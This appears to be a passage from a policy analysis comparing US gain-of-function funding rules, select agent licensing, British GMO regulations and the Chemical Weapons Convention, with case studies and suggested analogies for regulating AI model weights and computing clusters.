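For several years the 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use research operated alongside the 2017 framework. In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace them all, partly because of concerns about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan. The new policy set up one category for dual-use research and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a report from the magazine Science reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, more studies would need special review, but the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before.

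COGR, an association of research institutions, thought the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and would place substantial burdens on staff. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He was disappointed that the government would not publish detailed information about the risky projects.

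The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the meantime, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this research by seven outcomes very similar to the seven experiments of 2012, but did not include a list of agents. The definition covered only research that could have "significant societal consequences".

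NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. In June it announced that it would end support for dangerous projects in countries of concern, such as China, and those with inadequate oversight, and would suspend all other dangerous projects. The order allowed exceptions to the suspension, but NIH would not accept requests for them. This made the suspension much stricter than the 2014 pause. According to press reports, NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, but its public notices don't give a total.

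The White House missed its own deadline of early September 2025. Reason (2025) quotes a critic who saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

### What applies in December 2026

The current rules, set out in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keep the seven outcomes and extend them to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants, food or the environment. The biggest change is that the government will not fund any project that meets the definition. Under the earlier policies, such a project usually went to reviewers who could approve it with safeguards.

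The policy divides risky experiments into two groups:

| Group | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could do serious harm to society | No federal funding |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, and could do the same kind of harm | Funding possible after an independent federal board reviews it |

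Suppose a team wants to find out whether a dangerous flu virus could become resistant to a new drug. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. If the team is trying to produce a resistant virus, the project appears to "seek" the outcome and so can't receive federal money. If the team is studying something else and resistance might appear by accident, the decision depends on how likely that is. The project counts as potential research only if relevant experts judge that there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of resistance, and the ban applies only if there is a "substantial risk". The policy gives no figure for either, so two careful committees could classify a 10% chance differently.

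A footnote complicates this further by directing reviewers to weigh the possible harm of research against its benefit for developing medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines. The footnote doesn't specify whether a large enough benefit exempts an experiment from the ban, which may be the most important question for the drug-resistance project.

The lead scientist first judges whether a project is covered and must attest to that judgement in writing. The institution then certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. For potential gain-of-function research, a committee at the institution writes a full risk assessment with the scientist, and the federal board has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The board may also audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project is not covered. If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the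 scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that a false certification could therefore lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

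One part of the policy is closer to an entity-based rule. The government won't fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or person on an official list. Even a harmless study of wheat would lose its funding if a listed institution carried it out abroad. The rule is easy to apply once officials have published the lists, but it has little to do with how dangerous an experiment is.

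The new system was not fully working by early December. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that suspended projects will stay suspended until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review board. The board, which could let some projects resume, was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, but neither appears to have been announced. The policy sets the guidance deadline at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so agencies could argue that they have until mid-January.

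### Reach through federal money

The government has relied on funding because it has few other powers over this research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety. The law on registering laboratories that hold certain agents is a partial exception, but privately funded research is otherwise generally outside federal policy.

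A condition on funding can still extend beyond the funded project. The oldest example is the NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976 and cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules. If an institution receives NIH support for such research, all its work of this kind must follow the Guidelines, whoever pays for it. A local biosafety committee must approve many of these experiments before they begin. The 2014 policy for institutions likewise covered all work with the 15 agents at an institution with federal life-science funding.

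The 2026 policy does this only partly. Institutions with federal life-science funding must check all their research in the field against the definitions. They must also give their main federal funder a yearly report on any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others pay for. But the ban and the review by the federal board apply only to federally funded projects. The table compares the rules for four laboratories that want to make H5N1 spread more easily.

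| Laboratory | 2014 policy for institutions | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| A university using a federal grant | The university reviews it | The government won't fund it |
| The same university using a foundation's money | The university reviews it | The university must report it, but may allow it |
| A company with a federal life-science grant for other work | The company reviews it | The company must report it, but may allow it |
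| A company with no federal money | Not covered | Not covered, though officials urge it to comply |

The same experiment in the same building can therefore be ineligible for one source of money and permitted with another. This is a strange result for research that the policy states nobody should do "in any circumstance". A university might well forbid the work anyway to avoid upsetting its largest funder. A company with no federal grants has less to fear, although the policy warns that it may find it harder to get federal money later.

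The policy also counts each legal entity as a separate research institution and doesn't mention affiliates, so a biotechnology group could apparently hold its federal grants in one company and do the risky work in another. The FRONTIER Act deals with a similar problem by adding up the spending of affiliated companies.

Trump's 2025 order was meant to fill the gap for private research. It gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research without federal funding and to propose any legislation they needed. The Congressional Research Service said earlier policies had not covered this research. That is true of research at independent companies, but the 2014 policy did cover privately funded work at universities subject to it. The gap was still open in July 2026. The U.S. Government acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all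 such research would require "additional statutory action", and left a working group to explore the options.

The bills in Congress would not necessarily extend oversight to privately funded research. The Risky Research Review Act, S. 854, would create a board in the executive branch to review proposed federal funding for high-risk research. The board would be more independent of the agencies that fund the research, but it would not review work that a company funds itself. The Congressional Research Service lists S. 738 as another bill restricting gain-of-function research. Both bills will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass them.

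NIH is trying to extend the existing method. In August it published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. According to NIH (2026), the draft would extend their scope from research with recombinant or synthetic molecules to research with any known or potential biohazard, including unmodified disease-causing microbes. It would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution with any NIH funding, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The agency also asked how to encourage institutions without NIH funding to comply voluntarily. Comments closed on 19 October. The new rules would start six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the Guidelines still apply.

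### Horsepox and the limits of a list

In 2016 scientists at the University of Alberta, in Canada, made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to smallpox and thought to be extinct in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, funded the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said that other vaccines already existed and that publishing the research could help someone re-create smallpox. The paper appeared in January 2018.

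American policy didn't apply to a Canadian laboratory working with private money. If Tonix had paid for the same work at an American university that received federal grants, the 2014 policy would have extended to the university's privately funded research. The seven kinds of experiment it covered included re-creating an extinct agent, but only if the agent was on its list of 15. The list included smallpox but not horsepox, so the university would have had no duty to review the project.

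The list failed here because the danger came from what people might learn from the work about a different virus. Horsepox itself isn't known to be a serious threat to humans. The 2017 framework probably wouldn't have covered the work either, because horsepox was unlikely to cause a pandemic.

The 2026 policy handles the case better because its seventh outcome covers any extinct biological agent, and its definition of serious harm to society can include an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from spreading knowledge. The university would therefore have to consider whether publication could help someone make smallpox. If it decided that the project met the definition, it would have to report the work to its federal funder, but federal policy wouldn't require it to stop. If Tonix had done all the work in its own laboratory without federal money, it wouldn't have had to report it.

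### Boston University and the meaning of "funded"

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80% of the mice it infected. The original virus killed all the mice it infected, while Omicron caused only mild illness.

The university said it had not needed NIH's approval because it had paid for the experiments itself, and NIH grants had supported only tools and techniques that the laboratory also used for other work. Its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the research. Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute that had awarded the grants, said that the applications had not described these experiments and that the institute would have wanted to discuss them beforehand.

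The dispute was partly about what counts as federally funded research. If a federal grant pays for a technique and a university pays for an experiment that uses it, it isn't obvious whether the experiment is federally funded. A narrow definition lets a laboratory avoid review by choosing which account to charge. But a broad one could subject almost everything a laboratory does to review, because scientists reuse their equipment and methods for years.

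The other disagreement was about whether the scientists had enhanced anything. The university said the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus, while critics said it was more dangerous than Omicron, the variant then infecting people. Both comparisons were accurate, at least in these mice, but the 2017 framework didn't settle which one a reviewer should use.

Neither of the older policies covered this case. The 2014 policy could apply to university-funded experiments, but its list contained no coronavirus. The 2017 framework could cover a coronavirus, but it applied only to federal funding decisions. Only the NIH Guidelines covered both the virus and the privately funded work, so the university's biosafety committee had to approve the research. NIH had no part in that local committee's decision.

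Under the 2026 policy, Boston University would have to check the experiment against the seven outcomes even if it paid for all the work itself. But the policy doesn't explain how to treat shared tools, which determines whether the ban applies or only the annual reporting requirement. It also doesn't specify which virus a reviewer should compare a hybrid with. The same argument could happen again, with much more money at stake.

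### The case for lists and the case for broad definitions

A list is easy to apply because a scientist can quickly tell whether a laboratory works with any of 15 agents, and an inspector can check. But the 2012 list contained no coronavirus, though SARS had appeared a decade earlier, and the government had added none by the time it replaced the policy in 2024. A list reflects what its writers feared at the time, which is a serious weakness when the purpose of the research is often to create something new.

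The new policy's supporters think it solves this problem. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but it is hard to see why that standard is less subjective. Deciding whether an experiment could seriously harm society takes far more judgement than checking whether an agent is on a list.

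Many scientists share this doubt. After the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the order's wording could stop fairly safe studies with large potential benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order but was less sure about the policy that followed. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism deserves attention because he wants strict controls and had praised the 2024 version for its clarity.

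The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects more strongly. It believes that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would reduce the chance of an accident, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result.

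The 2014 pause gives some support to the scientists' concern, since NIH later allowed almost half of the projects it had stopped. The new rules could produce many more false alarms because institutions have to check everything. Suppose a university has 1,000 life-science projects, of which 5 are potentially dangerous, and its staff wrongly flag 2% of the others:

995 × 0.02 ≈ 20

Even if the staff catch all 5 dangerous projects, about four in every five flagged projects will be harmless. Each one could need a full risk assessment and wait up to 90 days for the federal board. If the staff miss one dangerous project, and the board audits a random quarter of the projects declared safe, the audit has a three-in-four chance of not including it.

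The penalties also push scientists towards caution. An institution could lose five years of funding if a project is wrongly declared safe, while wrongly flagging a project delays it by a few months. A scientist might reasonably flag anything doubtful or avoid the topic. The board's annual report would not show the avoided research, because the scientist would never have applied.

Broad wording also leaves gaps. Research done entirely on computers is outside the ban unless it involves a listed country, institution or person, even if researchers design a new form of a dangerous agent. The rules apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make the agent. The exemption is sensible for most computational biology, but it means the start-up with a dangerous biology model could train and sell it without meeting any condition in the policy. The White House plans to convene a group of agencies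 to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

The 2024 policy combined these approaches, using a much longer list of agents for dual-use research and a general definition for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Scientists would have been able to check most projects against the list and make difficult judgements about only a few. This seems better than either method alone, but nobody knows how well it would have worked, because the order came one day before the policy was due to start.

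## Licensing laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

A company with no federal money could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily without breaking any condition of the 2026 funding policy, but it would need permission to have the virus. Under the select agent rules, nobody in the United States may possess, use or transfer certain microbes and toxins without a certificate of registration. These include avian influenza virus, Ebola virus, ricin and the foot-and-mouth virus that escaped at Pirbright. The rules apply to government agencies, universities and companies, whoever pays for the work.

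The rules combine the two approaches to scope. They apply to organisations that hold dangerous pathogens and place most of the duties on the organisation. A few kinds of experiment also need separate approval.

### From transfers to possession

Congress took a narrower approach in 1996. The year before, an Ohio man had ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory microbes. Having the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The 1996 law regulated such transfers by requiring laboratories to register before they sent or received listed agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to report it.

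In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The US government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory that held it legitimately, though he died before prosecutors charged him. If that is right, a rule about transfers between laboratories could not have stopped him, because he already had access to the spores.

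Long before the investigation ended, a law of June 2002 extended the registration requirement to possession of dangerous pathogens, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued interim rules that December (Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2005). CDC now runs the scheme jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture.

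### What registration involves

| Part of the rules | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| Registration | Possession of a listed agent or toxin |
| Security, biosafety and emergency plans | The organisation, at its registered location |
| Background checks | Each person who could get hold of an agent |
| Approval of restricted experiments | Three kinds of work |

eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* contains CDC's half of the rules. A certificate covers only the agents and activities it names, at one physical location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings. It lasts up to three years. The organisation must appoint a "Responsible Official" who is physically present at the site, and must get approval before it changes its rooms, agents or activities.

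Everyone with access needs government approval after an FBI records check. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so the rule covers someone who could open the freezer but never does. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, according to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which is run jointly by CDC and APHIS. The FBI's checks disqualified 18 people that year, mostly because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. A records check would reveal little about a trusted scientist who turned dangerous. Since 2012, employers have also had to assess staff before they get access to the riskiest agents, known as Tier 1, and keep monitoring them afterwards (Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2012).

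Officials can inspect a site without warning. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, 17% of them commercial companies, and carried out 196 inspections. In 2025, when a 43-day lapse in government funding limited its work, it issued 164 final inspection reports (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

The list of restricted experiments is much shorter than the funding policy's list of seven outcomes. A laboratory needs special approval to give a listed agent resistance to a drug, if the agent isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. It also needs approval to make DNA containing the genes for the most lethal toxins, or to combine the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 in certain ways. Officials received two requests in 2024, both about botulinum toxin, and approved both.

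Making H5N1 more transmissible is not on this list. The company would have to add the project to its certificate, and officials could refuse if they thought it necessary to protect public health. But most of the rules concern how safely a laboratory can hold a virus rather than whether anyone should do the experiment.

### Where the covered part of an organisation ends

When a university registers a laboratory, the rules apply to the registered rooms and the people who can enter them, not to unrelated departments such as history. For each agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record where it is kept, down to the freezer, and who takes it out and returns it. The laboratory must also log every entry to the area, and an approved person must escort any cleaner or repairer who might otherwise reach an agent.

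Anyone may ask officials to exclude a weakened strain from the rules if it no longer poses a severe threat. If officials agree, other laboratories can use the strain without registering. The rules apply again if somebody later restores its virulence.

These exclusions carry some risk. In 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died after catching a weakened plague strain that officials had excluded. The strain was harmless to most people because it had trouble taking up iron, but he had an undiagnosed condition that left too much iron in his body. The programme says no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003, which is consistent with his death because the strain no longer counted as a select agent.

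The rules also exempt small amounts of some toxins, but the limit applies to each lead scientist, not to the organisation. A lead scientist may hold up to 1 gram of ricin without registering, so ten at one university could hold 10 grams between them.

Hospital and diagnostic laboratories are exempt because they can't know what a sample contains until they test it. If they find a listed agent, they must report it and usually destroy it or pass it on within seven days. They must also report accidents, and unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 reports of releases in 2024. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, so most of these reports describe fairly minor events. Even so, most of the known accidents happened in laboratories that officials don't license or inspect.

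The list leaves out viruses involved in some of the research that worried people most. It doesn't include horsepox or the COVID-19 virus, so the Boston University hybrid would not have needed registration.

### Texas A&M University, 2006 to 2008

In February 2006 a Texas A&M researcher caught brucellosis, a disease that causes fever, after being exposed in a high-containment laboratory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, university officials knew about the infection but did not report it to the CDC, although the rules required them to. That April, three other researchers tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university did not promptly report that either (Dallas Morning News, 2007).

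CDC learned of the brucellosis case a year late, and only after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, requested the university's records under Texas's public information law. Registration therefore does not ensure that regulators know about accidents. If a private company had owned the laboratory, the Sunshine Project would have had no such right to its records.

On 20 April 2007, CDC stopped Texas A&M's work with *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, and on 30 June it extended the order to all select agents and toxins. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that investigators then spent five days on site and produced a 21-page report. They found that researchers had studied both bacteria without the necessary approval. They also found that vials of *Brucella* were missing and that unauthorised workers had access to infectious agents, according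 to EHS Today's *University Agrees to Pay $1 Million for Lab Safety Breaches* (2008).

The CDC's suspension of work at Texas A&M's biodefense lab stopped projects that had nothing to do with either accident. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension (CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). The breadth was probably justified, because many of the faults lay in the organisation. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the federal record of the settlement, lists an allegation that the Responsible Official was not familiar with the rules. Stopping only one project makes little sense if the person in charge of every project doesn't know the rules. Where the faults are limited, officials can suspend part of a registration and let other work continue.

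In February 2008 the government accepted the university's offer of $1 million. Most earlier penalties had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, and the university itself had proposed $10,000 the previous September, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. Its new president said she offered so much to restart the work sooner. By then the suspension had lasted nearly eight months, and the university had an $18 million federal grant for this kind of research (CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008)). The university seems to have worried much more about losing permission to work than about the fine.

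A Texas A&M official defended the university's silence about Q fever by saying that its health policy at the time did not require it to report "mere exposure", according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. OpenAI could make a similar argument under SB 53, because most of that law's reporting categories require actual harm. The argument would be much harder to make under the select agent rules, which require a laboratory to immediately report a release beyond its main containment barriers, or one that exposes a worker, even if nobody falls ill. None of the 273 releases reported in 2024 caused an illness, so a rule like SB 53's would have produced hardly any of those reports.

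### Britain's risk classes

In Britain, *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* require a laboratory to notify the authorities of its premises before first using them for work with genetically modified organisms. Its later obligations depend on the risk, and the regulations do not rely on a list of dangerous organisms.

| Risk class of work with microbes | Before the work starts |
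|---|---|
| 1 (little or no risk) | Notify the premises |
| 2 (low risk) | Notify the premises and the work |
| 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk) | Notify both and get written consent for the work |

These duties apply to universities, hospitals and companies. In the United States, by contrast, NIH's rules on similar research apply only to institutions that receive NIH funding.

The laboratory assesses the risk itself, and from class 2 upwards it must get advice from a genetic modification safety committee. According to the explanatory note to the regulations, the regulator may ask for more information, and work must then stop or wait until the regulator agrees it can go ahead. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that a notification doesn't necessarily lead to a visit. A laboratory that puts dangerous work in class 1 could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

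The British approach works much better for new pathogens. The Boston University hybrid was a genetically modified virus, so a British laboratory would have had to assess it and would presumably have needed consent. These regulations don't cover unmodified viruses, but Britain has separate rules for those, including the licence that applied at Pirbright.

### Cost and deterred research

*Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reported that, before the possession rules took effect, CDC expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. That range is too wide to give much idea of the cost to a typical laboratory. Far fewer organisations registered, with about 350 on the register in 2007 and 230 at the end of 2024.

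It is hard to tell how much of this decline the rules caused. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed to hold the agents, but a laboratory that had given up its research because of the paperwork could truthfully have said the same. One new applicant waited from 2019 to 2024 for approval, though the programme didn't report whether officials or the applicant caused the delay.

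The best evidence that the rules deter research comes from the regulators. In a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, APHIS (2024) removed five agents from the list, including all three listed species of *Brucella*. APHIS said that the regulations "limit the amount and types of research" into countermeasures and treatments, and that removing the agents should let more organisations do safe research. It did not estimate how much research had already been lost. But laboratories registered these three species with CDC more often than any other agents in 2024, so the change could affect many laboratories. If the Texas A&M brucellosis case happened today, the select agent rules would not require a report.

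Officials have relaxed some rules, but in 2024 they refused to exclude from regulation a weakened strain of African swine fever virus that Vietnam has approved as a live vaccine for pigs. American scientists who want to study that strain still need to register.

### Weights, computing clusters and knowledge

Possession works as a trigger for licensing because a pathogen is a physical thing in a known place. An inspector can count the vials and compare the total with the inventory. A similar law might cover several things that AI companies hold, some of which fit this model better than others.

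| What the pathogen rules rely on | Model weights | Computing cluster | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed location | Partly, since copies can sit on many servers | Yes | No |
| A count that could reveal a theft | No, because a thief leaves the original behind | Yes | No |
| A list of people with access | Yes, until the company publishes the weights | Yes, though customers may use it remotely | Partly, through checks on staff |
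| Danger known in advance | Rarely | No, because it depends on what the cluster runs | Sometimes |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A virus poses a similar problem, because a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more, leaving the number of vials unchanged. Even an honest inventory can be wrong, as the forgotten smallpox at NIH showed. CDC has proposed a new form for reporting discoveries of unregistered agents, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

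The bigger problem with weights is deciding which models to list. Plague was known to be dangerous before anyone wrote a list, because it had killed millions of people. A new model has no such history, so officials could list it only after somebody had tested it, and the law would not cover much of its training. They could instead list every model above a compute threshold, but then the law would have the same faults as the threshold.

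The rule on weakened strains would be worth copying. A regulator could exempt a model whose developer had removed its knowledge of biological weapons, and apply the rules again if anyone restored that knowledge. This could work while the model stayed inside a registered company, but it would do little once the weights were public, because anyone who downloaded them could try to reverse the change.

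Computing clusters are the closest match in AI. They are hard to hide, and an inspector can visit them without warning. But the same chips can train a hacking agent or answer questions about recipes, so a licence for the cluster alone would cover a lot of harmless work. The select agent rules avoid this problem by not regulating laboratory equipment, but this also carries risks. CIDRAP News' *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'* describes a report that found the government's own sales of such equipment posed a serious danger.

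A better use of clusters might be to follow the British pattern. A developer would notify the regulator once of each cluster, then of any hazardous work there, such as testing an agent's hacking ability with its safeguards off, and would need consent for the most dangerous classes of work. The regulator would then know which clusters to check, although the developer would still have to classify its own work and legislators would need to specify who is responsible when one company rents another's chips.

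Knowledge is the part of AI research that fits this licensing model worst. The select agent rules cover DNA that can produce a listed virus, but not the same genetic sequence written down. A laboratory needs a certificate to hold the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, but anyone can read its sequence online. An AI law could require background checks for staff who know a company's most valuable training methods, much as the select agent rules do for people with access to listed pathogens. But a laboratory that gives up its registration must prove that it has destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered laboratory. An AI company could try to do the same with its model weights, but not with its former employees' knowledge of its training methods.

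## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons based on what somebody intends to do with a chemical. The ban does not rely on a list, unlike the select agent rules, which apply to a microbe only after officials have listed it. Almost every country belongs to the treaty, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. The treaty also has lists and quantity thresholds, but these mainly help inspectors decide where to look.

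### How purpose defines a weapon

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

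The treaty permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement. A water company may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it over a town.

The definition covers chemicals not yet invented, because it depends on a chemical's effect on the body and its holder's purpose. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the drafters meant to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" in types and quantities that no permitted purpose could justify.

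The test of purpose mattered in 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents decades earlier, but none of them was on the treaty's lists. The agent was still a chemical weapon under Article II, because the attackers intended it for murder. In 2019, the treaty's members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to the lists, including Novichok agents. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that this was the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect.

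Such a broad definition can also cover far too much. Carol Anne Bond, an American microbiologist, put toxic chemicals on the door knob, car and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the treaty in the United States, and on a literal reading they were right, since she had no permitted purpose. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out her conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local crime.

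The bigger practical problem is that inspectors can't see intentions. Many chemicals have both peaceful and hostile uses, and a factory that makes an ingredient for plastics might look the same whatever its owner plans to do with the product. The condition about type and quantity helps because it lets an outsider check whether the chemicals fit the stated purpose. For example, a hospital could not plausibly need two tonnes of nerve agent for research. But inspectors first have to know which of the world's many laboratories and factories to visit.

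### Schedules and quantities

The treaty's lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as having a history as weapons and little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, while industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal, though fewer duties to declare it apply.

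The detailed rules are in the treaty's Verification Annex. Schedule 1 is the subject of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*. A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the annex limits where it can make them:

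| Place of production | Permitted purpose | Yearly limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | Any of the four | The country's one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility per country | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other facilities that the government approves | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

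A university laboratory can make 99 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year for medical research, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to tell the OPCW. The exemption spares many small laboratories from paperwork and lets inspectors concentrate on places that could supply an army. But 99 grams of a nerve agent could kill a lot of people, so the limit is better suited to preventing chemical warfare than murder or terrorism. The ban itself has no minimum quantity, so a laboratory that made one gram for an attack would break it.

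The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the thresholds for the other chemicals in Part VII (Schedule 2), Part VIII (Schedule 3) and Part IX (carbon-based chemicals not on any schedule).

| Chemical | Declare the site above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
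| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled, containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes at one plant |
| Other unscheduled carbon-based chemicals | 200 tonnes across the site | 200 tonnes across the site |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to a plant that makes, processes or uses up the chemical. The Schedule 3 thresholds count only production, so a factory could buy 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and turn it into plastic without having to declare its site. The rows for unscheduled chemicals partly cover what a list of named chemicals misses. A plant that makes large amounts of phosphorus compounds may have equipment that could also make nerve agents, so inspectors have a reason to know where it is even if all its products are harmless.

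A site that crosses an inspection threshold may still wait decades for an inspection. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW selects sites at random, with some weighting for geography and risk. A country can receive at most 20 of these inspections a year, or 3 plus 5% of its declared sites if that is lower. In a country with 1,000 such sites, the average site would therefore be inspected at most once every 50 years.

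A government that suspects a violation can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not. This is the treaty's main tool against secret laboratories, but no government used it in the treaty's first 25 years. The requesting government would have to accuse another country openly, and it would need some idea of where to look.

### One company's declarations

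Suppose a company has a research laboratory and a bulk plant on the same site. In one year they do the following work:

| Work | Declare it? | Routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory makes 60 g of a Schedule 1 chemical for cancer research | No, it is under 100 g | No |
| The plant uses 6 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical to make dyes | Yes, it is over 1 tonne | No, it is under 10 tonnes |
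| The plant makes 250 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical for plastics | Yes, it is over 30 tonnes | Possible, because it is over 200 tonnes |
| The plant makes 150 tonnes of an unscheduled pesticide containing phosphorus | Yes, it is over 30 tonnes | No, it is under 200 tonnes |
| The laboratory designs 10,000 new molecules on a computer | No | No |

Doctors have used one Schedule 1 chemical, a nitrogen mustard, as a cancer drug, so a company's laboratory could realistically want to make it for cancer research. To make 150 grams, the company would need its government's approval. The government would have to send the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a technical description of a new facility at least 180 days before work began, then report each year on what the laboratory had made and planned to make. Inspectors would also visit.

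If the laboratory made the same 60 grams to develop protection against chemical weapons, the exemption wouldn't apply, because it doesn't cover protective purposes. Work on an antidote could plausibly be either medical or protective. The thresholds were supposed to spare inspectors from judging purpose, but here the laboratory has to decide what the work is for before it knows which threshold applies.

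The plastics ingredient is the only item that could bring inspectors to the site. They would mainly inspect the bulk plant, partly to check that nobody was making Schedule 1 chemicals outside the rules. *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part I* defines a "plant site" to include its research laboratories, so the inspectors could ask to see the company's laboratory to clear up an ambiguity. They would have to agree with the government on how much they could see. A laboratory across town would not be part of the site.

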